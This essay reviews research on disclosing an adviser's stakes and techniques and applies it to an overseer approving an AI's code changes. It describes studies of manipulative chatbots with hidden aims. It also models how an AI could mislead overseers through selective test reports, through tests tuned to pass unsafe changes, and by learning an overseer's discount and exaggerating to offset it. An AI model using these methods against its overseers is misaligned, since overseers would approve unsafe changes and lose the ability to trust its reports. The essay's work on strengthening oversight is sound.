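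Advisers whose stake was disclosed raised their suggestions by $4 on average. Their estimators moved further from the suggestions, but by less than $2.50, which was not a statistically significant increase. Disclosure therefore made the estimators' errors larger. Estimators also earned less per round ($1.25 instead of $1.59) and advisers earned more ($1.86 instead of $1.50), though both differences fell just short of significance.

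The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, because students tended to undervalue the jars and the exaggeration raised their guesses. Individual guesses varied widely, so many estimators discounted far too much or far too little even though the average was accurate.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. They push harder because they expect the listener to discount their advice, and they feel it is acceptable to exaggerate to a listener who has been warned. In a follow-up, people judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. Some advisers held back after disclosure for fear that obvious exaggeration would lose them the listener's trust, but more pushed harder.

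The jars were hard to judge, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses from detailed information sheets. This time, disclosure made people discount the advice significantly, which tended to improve their guesses, but they still earned less with disclosure than without it. In a later replication, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but listeners' estimates changed little or not at all.

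Part of the problem is that a number influences people's estimates even when they know where it came from. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to make them answer too high, others that the source wanted a low answer, and others that the figure was random. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the figures, and none of the warnings had a significant effect.

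Disclosure can also make listeners trust advice less but follow it more. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended one of two dice rolls for prizes, and some advisers won a prize only if the listener chose the worse roll. Of the listeners who got bad advice, 52% followed it when they knew nothing of the adviser's stake, and 81% followed it when the adviser disclosed the stake. Listeners who heard the disclosure said they trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable refusing it, since refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. Listeners were far less likely to follow the bad advice when an outside source told them about the stake privately. People may feel less embarrassed about refusing an AI, but an overseer who works with it every day, or who answers to the company that supplies it, might feel a similar discomfort. It is safer for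 someone other than the AI to tell the overseer what the AI stands to gain.

People who received a single piece of conflicted advice took it more or less at face value, whether or not they knew of the conflict. When they also heard from an unconflicted adviser, they gave the conflicted advice less weight. This seemed to happen only if they got both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict and which did not, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. Robertson (2011), in *Biased Advice*, likewise finds that disclosure helps when unbiased advisers are available, but that it may do harm when the adviser knows far more than the listener, as a highly capable AI does compared with its overseer.

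### Sponsored advice from a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested persuasion with a commercial stake on 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either ordinary search or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or how well it suited the reader. Readers who weren't influenced by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

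| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

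With the warning and labels, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower. This difference was not statistically significant, and the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. The chatbot had raised the share 41.2 points above the 20% benchmark, so the disclosure removed about 14% of its influence. A listener with a calibrated discount would have removed nearly all of it, because the chatbot would have praised whichever books the researchers had picked. The researchers ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one and recruited the two groups separately, which weakens the comparison.

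The readers did not seem to regret their choices at first. When they could give up their book for $1, the share who kept it did not differ significantly between the five groups. After the researchers explained the whole experiment and repeated the offer, that share fell by about 5 points in each group that had met a persuading chatbot, including the group that had seen labels. Readers in that group evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

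The labels probably didn't reveal most of the persuasion. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the strongest predictors of a reader choosing a sponsored book were warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label on one book can't tell from it that the chatbot has undersold the other four. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots used almost the same tactics with the labels as without, so unlike Cain's advisers, they did not push harder to make up for the disclosure. They did occasionally present sponsorship as a sign that a book was good.

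Hiding the persuasion made the chatbots more restrained, which reduced their influence by about 20 points. Labelling reduced it by about 6 points at most, according to the main estimate. A seller choosing between the two would sell more sponsored books by persuading openly with labels. So a rule that requires only labels gives companies little reason to make their chatbots less persuasive.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's economics experiment, by contrast, a message about the source's interests clearly reduced persuasion. The strongest warning of partisan bias cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and a milder warning that didn't mention OpenAI's chief executive cut it by 23%. People who read the strongest warning were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again and trusted chatbots slightly less in general.

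ChatGPT argued as it did because it was following the consensus among economists, not because of the bias alleged in those warnings. Yet people discounted its advice by about 28%, while the book buyers took only about 14% off advice that the sponsorship had shaped entirely. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because opinions and book choices are very different outcomes, but they suggest that people discount more for an interest they dislike than for one that determined the message.

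### What an AI stands to gain

A book buyer can picture a sponsor's payment, but it's less clear what it means for an AI itself to have a stake. Only some of the possible answers describe a stake whose size anyone could state.

A company could print the size of a sponsor's payment next to its recommendation, but the payment alone doesn't determine b, which is how far the adviser wants to move the decision. Suppose a company earns $8 if all users get a change, and proportionally less if fewer do. Refunds and lost customers cost it $100 times the squared difference between the share of users who get the change and the right share. Its profit is then highest at a share 8/(2 × 100) = 0.04 above the right one. If the loss were about $33 times the squared difference, the company would want a share 0.12 too high, and at $16 it would want one 0.25 too high. Disclosing the $8 would be truthful in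 all three cases, but the adviser could send four believable messages in the first, two in the second and none in the third. The overseer needs to know how much the adviser loses from a bad decision as well as what it earns from a favourable one.

The payment also goes to the company, while the AI acts on instructions. In the book experiment, no sponsor paid anyone, and the chatbots promoted the books because the researchers had told them to. A company that received one cent per sale and one that received $5 could write the same instructions and get the same conversations, so a reader would learn more from the instructions than from the fee.

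Developers who train an AI on whether overseers accept its proposals can also say exactly how many points an acceptance earned. The number means nothing by itself, since doubling every reward leaves the AI's best course of action unchanged. For yes-or-no decisions, overseers need to know how the AI's gain depends on whether the proposed change is safe. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, reach a similar conclusion for any choice that depends on which of two situations is real. Whether an adviser can convey anything depends more on how its payoffs differ between the two situations than on whether it ranks the options as the listener does in either one.

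The AI in the earlier example earned one point for approval whether or not the change was safe, so its recommendation was worthless, and a larger reward would not have changed that. Suppose it also loses five points whenever people discover that a change it recommended was unsafe. If they discover 10% of unsafe changes, the AI still gains half a point on average by recommending an unsafe change. If they discover 30%, it loses half a point on average, so it recommends only safe changes and the overseer can believe it. A useful disclosure would therefore include the reward for approval, the penalty for a recommendation found to be unsafe, and the share of unsafe changes that people discover. Developers know the first two, and would have to estimate the third by thoroughly checking a sample of approved changes.

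Even a listener who knows all the rewards used to train an AI may not know what the AI learned from them. An AI rewarded when reviewers approved its work might have learned to propose only small, easy changes, or to write summaries that tired reviewers accept. Both habits would have earned the same reward, but each calls for a different correction.

The AI could also have picked up a goal that nobody meant to give it, such as keeping its own earlier code in use. That goal can't be measured in money or any other agreed unit, and the developers can't state its size if they don't know it exists. Finding it would require auditing the AI. Until someone finds it, the statement "the AI earns one point if you approve" could be accurate and still lead the overseer to correct for the wrong thing.

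## Does it help to know which techniques are being used?

A listener may be able to recognize a persuader's technique without knowing what the persuader stands to gain. An overseer who learns that the AI chose which tests to mention after seeing the results has a reason to doubt the report, even if nobody can state the AI's goal. How much this knowledge helps depends on whether the AI discloses the technique once, in general terms, or every time it uses it.

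### Announcing a technique and marking each use

The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes two kinds of transparency for nudges, which steer people by the way a choice is laid out. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), he considers a school cafeteria that puts healthy food first in the line because students tend to take what they reach first. The cafeteria has what Bovens calls type interference transparency if the school announces that it uses such methods, and token interference transparency if students can recognise each particular arrangement when they meet it.

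A government could announce that it will splice subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes, but viewers still couldn't spot any particular picture. Bovens concludes that an announcement isn't enough, and that a watchful person must be able to recognise each use. He doesn't demand a sign beside the food, because he thinks these techniques "work best in the dark".

Our overseer does better when the AI marks each selective report than when it only announces that it sometimes selects its tests. Of the earlier 200 proposals, 100 came with selective reports (45 safe) and 100 with full reports (70 safe). If the AI announces only that it selects its tests half the time, the overseer can work out that 115 of the 200 proposals are safe, or 57.5%, and so approves them all. Under the same scoring as before, the total is +30, the same as for an overseer who had heard nothing.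 If the AI instead marks each selective report, the overseer can reject those 100 proposals and approve the others, for a total of +40.

Marking a technique helps the listener only when that technique goes with weaker evidence. If the AI puts the number 40 in the first line of all 200 reports, tagging that wording would not help the listener tell the selective reports from the full ones.

Teaching people about persuasion techniques in general changes what they do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), about half of 274 Americans played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the replies that would earn the highest reward, and they saw how models use emotional appeals and personalisation. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to one of three AI persuaders. One asked for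 a charity donation, one asked for money without stating a cause, and one recommended hotels and featured some of them.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the charity one, so people seem to have discounted every appeal. The amounts paid hint that they also became more selective. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the others did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the AI that had no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these figures leave out everyone who refused, so the tutorial may have changed who paid as well as how much.

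Research on nudges has a longer history of testing labels on individual uses of a technique, and the results are not what Bovens expected. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed experiments in which a message told people about a nudge when they encountered it. Most tested defaults, which are options that apply unless people choose something else. In one, the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50% when the researchers disclosed the default. In nearly all the others, disclosure did not weaken the nudge, and in some it made people more likely to go along with it.

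Michaelsen suggests that defaults may still influence people after disclosure because many of them don't understand the notice. In several of the studies, only about half of the participants, or fewer, could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what the researchers had disclosed. People could instead be accepting defaults as a harmless influence once they know about them, but the studies are a weak test of this if so many participants didn't understand the notices. The notices also had effects of their own, and in one study a disclosure moved people slightly more than the default it disclosed.

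### An interface that marks manipulative replies

Smith and colleagues ran the most direct test with conversational AI. They built an interface called DISARM and tried it on 488 people. Participants first rated how true eight statements were on a 0–100 scale. The system then offered each of them topics on which their belief was weak, and they chose one to ask an AI about. The AI had a hidden, harmful aim. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them toward high-risk decisions.

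Before each reply, the AI made a private plan in which it could choose one of 17 tactics, such as flattery, scarcity or an appeal to authority, and one of five hidden incentives. It backed off when people resisted and stopped using a tactic after three uses.

About half of the participants saw an ordinary chat. The others did too until the AI's third reply, when a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, any reply that used a manipulative tactic carried a small tag showing whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be affecting the reader and described the incentive behind it. A summary showed a running count of the tactics used in the conversation.

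Belief moved 15.3 points toward the AI's aim in the ordinary chat and 3.3 points with DISARM, a difference of 12 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 16). That is a drop of about 78%, larger than the halving Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got from a card that disclosed the bot's aim and instructions together.

Unusually, this study lets us judge roughly how large the discount should be. The AI argued for its side because the researchers had given it a harmful aim, so its advice should have moved people little or not at all, and people with DISARM came close to that. But every participant met a manipulative AI, so somebody who reacted to the notice by distrusting everything the chatbot said would have done just as well as somebody who read each tag and weighed each argument. To tell these two reactions apart, the researchers would have needed a group that used the interface with an honest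 adviser, and perhaps another where some tags were wrong.

There are signs of both reactions. People with DISARM rated the AI's intentions much lower (3.5 on a seven-point scale, against 5.0 in the ordinary chat) and found the advice more biased. Their belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind also fell further by the end of the study. But their confidence in their own answers rose by about 11 points, the same as in the ordinary chat, so the tags didn't make them unsure about the topic.

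Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages that people in the DISARM group sent to the AI. In 40.5% the user went along with the conversation. In 28.4% the user argued with the substance, for instance by asking for citations, and in 24% the user tried to change how the AI was responding, for instance by asking for other options. Only 4.6% challenged the AI's motives. People whose messages mostly went along tended to move further toward the AI's aim, while challenging its motives had no reliable link with the direction people moved. These are correlations, and stubborn people probably both argue more and move less.

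Still, the pattern makes sense. A tag that names flattery gives the reader a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show whether the advice is good. To judge that, the reader has to evaluate the advice itself.

### The tactic or the incentive?

DISARM's explanations gave the tactic and the hidden incentive together, so the experiment doesn't show that naming tactics alone works. Smith and colleagues say they can't attribute the result to any one part of the interface. Disclosing the incentive may have produced most of the effect, in which case the experiment belongs with the evidence on disclosing stakes. The opening notice that the chatbot could be manipulative may also have been enough by itself.

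Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that named tactics are the main source of a persuader's influence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI while making hypothetical decisions about money or personal conflicts. One AI tried to help, one had a hidden aim of steering people to a harmful option, and one had the same hidden aim plus a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

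The textbook strategies made the manipulative AI easier to catch without clearly making it more effective. In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful AI, 42.3% with the AI that had only the aim, and 41.5% with the AI that also had the strategies. In the money decisions, both manipulative AIs got people to switch about 60% of the time, but 28.9% of the people who met the AI with the strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who met the AI with only the aim.

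This experiment tested what makes an AI manipulative, not the effect of disclosure. It does show that a developer can't disclose an AI's techniques simply by publishing the list it was given, because the AI that was given only an aim, with no list, worked out for itself how to achieve it.

The tags in DISARM came from the AI's own plan. The researchers had first tried to label replies without the plan. Two of them independently labelled the tactics and incentives in 100 replies, and a language model then labelled the same replies from the text alone. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored only 0.01 to 0.11 against the humans, so the researchers dropped this approach.

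A better model might do better, but the two humans only scored between 0.35 and 0.49 against each other. If two researchers who study manipulation often disagree on whether a sentence is an appeal to authority, there may be no correct label for a model to find. Warmth can be flattery or good manners, depending on the speaker's motive, which the text doesn't always show. An honestly written plan does. The AI in this experiment was told to make a plan and had no reason to disguise it, but an overseer can't count on that.

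### When the AI discloses its whole method

Tags reveal a technique piece by piece. An AI could disclose much more by publicly committing to one method of testing and reporting before it sees a proposal. If it always reports the result truthfully, and the overseer knows exactly how often safe and unsafe changes will pass, there is no hidden tactic left to expose.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a persuader can still gain. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the full outcome to a judge. The same numbers fit our overseer, who starts at 30% confidence and approves at 50%.

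The AI's best test passes all 30 of the safe changes in every 100, since each of these makes a pass more believable. It also passes as many unsafe changes as it can get away with. If it passes a share q of the 70 unsafe ones, the chance that a passing change is safe is

30 / (30 + 70q).

This stays at 50% or more as long as q is at most 3/7. So the AI picks a test that passes three in seven unsafe changes, or 30 of the 70. In total 60 of the 100 changes pass, and exactly half of them are safe. The overseer, who knows all this, approves all 60. (If the overseer would rather reject when the odds are exactly even, the AI can pass 29 unsafe changes instead of 30, and very little changes.)

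The AI gets 60 approvals. If it had revealed everything it could find out about each change, it would have got 30.

No single approval is a mistake given what the overseer knows, although it can look like a trick that the overseer approves 60% of changes while knowing that 70% are unsafe. A pass means the change has a 50% chance of being safe, and a fail means it is certainly unsafe. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the average belief that a change is safe is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as the overseer's initial belief. Any message leaves this average unchanged if the listener updates correctly, so a persuader can spread the listener's beliefs out but can't raise their average.

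The AI gains from spreading out the overseer's estimates because the overseer switches from rejecting to approving at 50%. Lowering the estimate for 40 changes from 30% to 0% doesn't hurt the AI, since the overseer would have rejected them anyway. Raising the estimate for the other 60 from 30% to 50% gets them all approved. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers frankly that a car isn't for them, and so becomes more believable to the rest.

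The table compares this test with the selective report from the file-access example.

| What the overseer has, per 100 proposals | Approved | Safe | Unsafe | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective report, taken at face value | 60 | 27 | 33 | −6 |
| Selective report, with those frequencies disclosed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI's best committed test | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
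| Full information | 30 | 30 | 0 | +30 |

Disclosing the method protects the overseer, whose result improves from −6 to 0. Once the overseer knows the frequencies, the selective report stops working, and the AI has to offer a better test to win any approvals. But the test only has to be slightly better, and it still lets through 30 unsafe changes, compared with 33 under the old report.

A listener who updates correctly can never do worse on average with the test than with no message, because they can always ignore the result. The overseer could reject everything and score 0, so approving after a pass is worthwhile only if it scores at least 0 on average. The AI designs the test to make that average exactly 0, which means only the AI gains from the test.

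None of this protects a listener who updates their beliefs incorrectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason.

As real examples of the commitment, Kamenica and Gentzkow point to medical trials, whose designs researchers must register before they enrol anyone, and to prosecutors in the United States, who must hand over evidence that favours the accused. For an AI that proposes code, the developer could similarly publish a fixed set of tests in advance. The AI could even keep some results back, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome is the same as long as the persuader can't fake the results it shows and the listener knows which tests it ran.

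"Bayesian Persuasion" also proves that a persuader who commits to a disclosure rule the listener knows gains at least as much as in any other kind of communication with a listener who updates correctly. An overseer can therefore check for excessive trust without knowing the AI's technique. If 30% of proposals are safe and the overseer approves only those it considers at least 50% likely to be safe, approvals should not stay above 60% for long. If the AI is getting 75% approved, the overseer is trusting it too much. But the overseer has to know the 30%, and a persuasive AI might shift that belief too.

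The overseer can also get some of the value back. Since a pass leaves the overseer exactly balanced, even a little extra information helps. A separate check that catches one in five unsafe changes would stop 6 of the 30 bad ones and raise the total from 0 to +6. This works only if the AI didn't expect the check. An AI that knew about it could loosen its test to pass 37 or 38 unsafe changes, so that about 30 would still get through and the total would return to 0.

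A firmer remedy is for the overseer to commit too, for example by announcing a threshold of 90% and sticking to it. The AI can then pass at most 3 unsafe changes along with the 30 safe ones, and the overseer's total is +27. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a listener who rejects everything short of certainty can force the persuader to reveal everything. Keeping to the threshold takes discipline, because the overseer will sometimes have to reject a change that is 80% likely to be safe. The commitment also requires a test that can reach 90%, or the overseer will reject many good changes and gain nothing.

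### Techniques with no telltale form

Flattery at least looks like something. Some of the techniques that work best on people don't look like techniques at all.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The models argued for an assigned side using one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and packing the conversation with facts and evidence. Packing in facts worked best, moving people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some strategies that psychologists have recommended did worse than that basic instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points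 of extra persuasion.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. It also made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. So a typical listener heard roughly 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 and 2 under the other strategies.

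The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that more inaccurate claims helped, after accounting for the total number of claims. The falsehoods look more like a side effect of producing many factual claims quickly.

If a company truthfully disclosed this technique by saying, "This AI persuades people by giving them many facts," the listener still wouldn't know how much to discount, because good teachers also give many facts. Subtracting 0.3 points for every claim would be a blanket discount, removing the effect of the true claims along with the false ones. If the listener knew that 38% of the claims were false, and each claim had moved them equally, they could subtract 38% of the shift. That would be a better correction, and a developer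 could measure and publish the percentage.

Marking each false claim would be better still, and it looks more feasible than marking tactics. Hackenburg and colleagues used software with web search to rate accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. This is only roughly comparable with the result for DISARM's failed classifier, because correlation and kappa are different measures. But it's plausible that software can check whether a claim is true more easily than it can tell flattery from friendliness.

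Marking false claims would do nothing about the selection of true facts, which may now be the larger part of the problem. The bot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested also led with facts. Nearly all of them were accurate, so there would have been very little to mark, yet the bot still moved people. The listener would need to know how many equally good facts the AI could have found for the other side. Hackenburg's models argued whichever side they were given, so 25 facts from one of them are little evidence that its side is right.

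Other techniques can't be described as a style. In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a listener's mind. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. With openly available models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline persuasive effect of 7.3, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The leading commercial models gained about 0.6 points in persuasive effect.

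A truthful label would read something like "we sent this because we predicted it would move you most", and it would appear on every reply. A listener can't detect the selection from the wording, because the model could have written any of the drafts anyway. The company could disclose the 2.3 points that selection adds, and a listener could subtract them. The listener would then be where the same AI would have left them without the selection, which may still be far from where the evidence would leave them.

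An AI can also adapt to things the listener never said. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In two of each person's four conversations, the chatbot received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning it. Halfway through, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupils.

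Before the announcement, people rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it was using the measurements. Afterwards the difference shrank to 0.3 points and was no longer significant. Over all four conversations, people's opinions moved about 0.6 points further toward the chatbot's side when it had the measurements. There was no clear evidence that the announcement changed this difference, but with 24 people the study could easily have missed a change. The announcement always came at the midpoint, so people may have rated the later conversations lower because they were tired or had got used to the chatbot.

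The announcement provided only what Bovens calls type transparency. It didn't reveal which replies the chatbot had adapted, and in one of the two later conversations the chatbot wasn't receiving any measurements. About 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it had the measurements, compared with 92% when it didn't, but nobody could spot that difference in a single reply. By Bovens's standard, the adaptation is closer to a subliminal image than to a cafeteria line, because even a watchful person couldn't notice it happening.

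Wei and colleagues recommend letting users inspect how the system adapts to them and giving them a mode that really doesn't use the signals. A company could do the same with the drafted replies by sending one at random instead of the most persuasive. The listener would then not need to discount for that technique, though they would have to trust that the company had switched it off.

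## Why does the persuader's knowledge of the listener weaken the other disclosures?

A company can disclose its AI's aim, gain and technique in one notice to everybody. But an AI that knows its listener can choose messages to suit that person and allow for how they will react to the notice. Some uses of this knowledge are easy to correct for, while others leave the listener badly wrong even when every statement in the notice is true.

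### Picking the fact this person will like

Ski resorts on Facebook advertise family activities to married people with children, and snowboarding and parties to younger people. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) uses this example to introduce a model of sellers that hold personal data and choose what to tell each customer.

In a simple version of the model, an offer has two merits. The listener values each at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the offer is worth the sum. The seller has room to mention only one merit and knows from its data which one this listener will value more. When the listener hears about that merit, they know what it is worth to them but have to guess the value of the other.

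Suppose the listener values the merit they hear about at 0.8. An unwary listener, who doesn't consider that the seller chose it with them in mind, expects the other merit to be worth the average, 0.5, and so values the offer at 1.3. A wary listener, who does consider this, realises that the other merit must be worth less than 0.8 to them. Any value from 0 to 0.8 is equally likely, so they expect it to be worth 0.4 and value the offer at 1.2.

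The right discount depends on the message. It is 0.1 for a merit worth 0.8, but 0.4 for a merit worth 0.2. In the second case, the unwary listener estimates 0.7 and the wary one 0.3. Applying the same discount to every message would therefore be wrong for most people. But the wary listener doesn't need the seller's records to calculate an estimate, only the rule "we show you whichever merit we expect you to prefer".

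The disclosed rule must include how many merits the seller chose from and how accurately the seller identifies the preferred one. If the seller chose from ten merits, an unwary listener who sees 0.8 estimates a total of 5.3 and a wary one 4.4. That gap of 0.9 compares with 0.1 when the seller chose from two. If the seller identifies the preferred merit only three times in four, the correct estimate in the two-merit case is 1.24. The seller could publish both facts about its method without showing anybody their profile.

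The next table shows how listeners do if they can turn down the offer for an alternative worth 1.

| What the seller shows | Listeners who accept | Average value of what they end up with |
|---|---|---|
| One merit at random | 50% | 1.125 |
| The preferred merit, to unwary listeners | 75% | 1.125 |
| The preferred merit, to wary listeners | 56% | 1.148 |
| Both merits | 50% | 1.167 |

Unwary listeners accept too often, but here they do no worse on average than if the seller had picked at random, because the good offers they would otherwise have missed make up for the bad ones they accept. These gains and losses balance whenever values are spread symmetrically around the average, because the alternative is worth exactly as much as an average offer. With a lopsided spread, unwary listeners could do better or worse. Wary listeners do better than with a random pick, because they can also infer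 something from a preferred merit about the one they didn't see.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that privacy rules can backfire when listeners are wary. Suppose the alternative is worth only 0.6. If the seller shows a random merit, 90% of listeners accept. If it uses its data to choose the merit and listeners are wary, 84% accept, so the seller would rather promise not to look at the data. Listeners shouldn't believe that promise, because if they did, the seller could secretly look and raise acceptance to 99%. A rule that requires listeners' consent makes the promise believable, since they would notice if the seller asked. The rule therefore raises acceptance from 84% to 90%, but lowers the average listener's result from 1.032 to 1.005.

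Competition can protect even unwary listeners. If two similar sellers both show each person the merit that person prefers, the person overestimates both offers but still picks the one with the higher merit, as a wary listener would. An overseer choosing between proposals from two similar AIs might be protected in the same way, but one who must approve or reject a single proposal is not. Neither is a customer whose only seller can set a personal price, because the seller can charge an unwary customer for the 0.1 by which they overestimate the offer's value.

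### Knowing the rule and using it

The wary listener in the model always applies the rule. Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people do. Participants estimated an average of numbers drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant and each of five computer players received one number. Everyone then joined a group according to whether their number was above or below 100, and participants saw mainly the numbers in their own group. They knew exactly how this worked, including that any player whose number they couldn't see must be in the other group.

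In one round, a participant had 130 and saw 130, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the sensible guess for each was 70, which gives an overall average of 110. Someone who averaged only the four visible numbers would answer 130, when the true answer was 106.

Most participants either corrected fully for the missing numbers or gave exactly the answer that comes from ignoring them. Poor arithmetic wasn't the main cause, because a large majority worked out the expected value of the missing numbers correctly when Enke asked about them directly. Drawing participants' attention to the players they couldn't see led most of them to correct fully, even though it gave them no help with the calculation. Showing them other participants' differing answers did not help, partly because those who ignored the missing numbers were fairly confident in their method.

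A seller that publishes its selection rule on a separate page gives customers enough information, but many won't use it. A notice beside the message would work better if it pointed to what is missing, for example "There is a second feature, and we expect you to like it less."

### A discount the AI expects

People who learn that an AI wants their approval often believe it only partway. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model such a listener with one number, α, the fraction of the way they move from their prior belief to the belief the evidence justifies. An overseer with an α of 0.5 who starts at 30% moves to 50% when the evidence justifies 70%.

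Suppose the AI again commits publicly to a test and reports the results truthfully. The overseer approves at 50%, so an AI that knows α needs a passing result to justify a belief of at least

0.3 + 0.2/α.

When α is 1, this is 50%, as in the earlier example with 60 approvals. The total again counts +1 for each safe change approved and −1 for each unsafe one.

| α | Belief a pass must justify | Approved, per 100 | Unsafe among them | Total |
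|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 59% | 51 | 21 | +9 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 43 | 13 | +17 |
| 2/7 (about 0.29) | 100% | 30 | 0 | +30 |
| Below 2/7 | No evidence is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discounting works much like publicly demanding a higher standard of proof. The more the overseer discounts (the lower α is), the better the AI's test has to be. When α is 0.7, 41% of the approved changes are unsafe, and when it is 0.5, 30% are. When α falls below 2/7, the overseer rejects everything.

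The AI's knowledge of α isn't what hurts the overseer here. If the AI wrongly thought the overseer believed everything, it would offer a test whose passes justify 50%. An overseer who halves every shift would then move only to 40% and reject every change, scoring 0 instead of +17. The opposite mistake helps the overseer. If α is 0.7 but the AI thinks it is 0.5, the overseer gets the stronger test and scores +17 instead of +9. Pan and colleagues give examples in which the listener gains when the persuader learns α, and others in which the listener loses. They also prove that, in their model, persuasion never leaves the listener worse off on average than no persuasion.

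Overseers could try to keep α private, but an AI can infer it from their decisions. It can start with strong evidence and weaken it in small steps until the overseer rejects a change. Starting from the strong side makes sense because the AI loses little when its evidence is slightly stronger than necessary, but loses the approval when it is slightly too weak. Pan and colleagues show that what the AI loses by having to learn α grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of decisions, which rises by only about a third between a thousand decisions and a million.

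When the AI is committed to its test, the overseer doesn't need to hear the AI's estimate of α, and hearing it could even do harm. If the overseer learned that they were discounting good evidence by half and stopped doing so, they would face a weaker test as soon as the AI adjusted, and their total would fall from +17 to 0.

### When nothing binds the AI to its evidence

Suppose the AI runs no public test and only states how likely each change is to be safe. The overseer still moves partway toward the number the AI gives. The same formula now gives the number the AI has to state, rather than the belief its evidence has to justify. If α is 0.5, the AI states 70% for every change. The overseer then approves all 100 changes, 70 of them unsafe, for a total of −40.

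If the overseer is more sceptical (a lower α), the AI just exaggerates more. It says 80% when α is 0.4 and 97% when α is 0.3. When α is below 2/7, the overseer rejects every change, including those an honest AI would have recommended. The AI is like the car dealer who raises the price because buyers subtract $500, except that it can choose how much to exaggerate to each overseer.

An AI's knowledge of the listener can defeat disclosures of its intent and stake. Each disclosure may make the overseer discount the AI's claims more, but an AI that can predict the discount can exaggerate enough to offset it. Disclosing the AI's estimate of α wouldn't solve this, because if the overseer responded by discounting more, the AI would exaggerate more. The useful disclosure is a reporting rule that the AI can't change afterwards, together with how often safe and unsafe changes pass under it.

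Selecting true facts falls between these cases. An AI that expects the overseer to halve every shift can keep choosing tests until its list would bring a trusting reader's estimate to 70%. The earlier report of 40 passed tests had that effect, although it justified an estimate of only 45%.

### Evidence that arrives in stages

Commitment protects a discounting overseer less when the AI can keep adding tests. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) studies listeners who discount each piece of evidence as it arrives.

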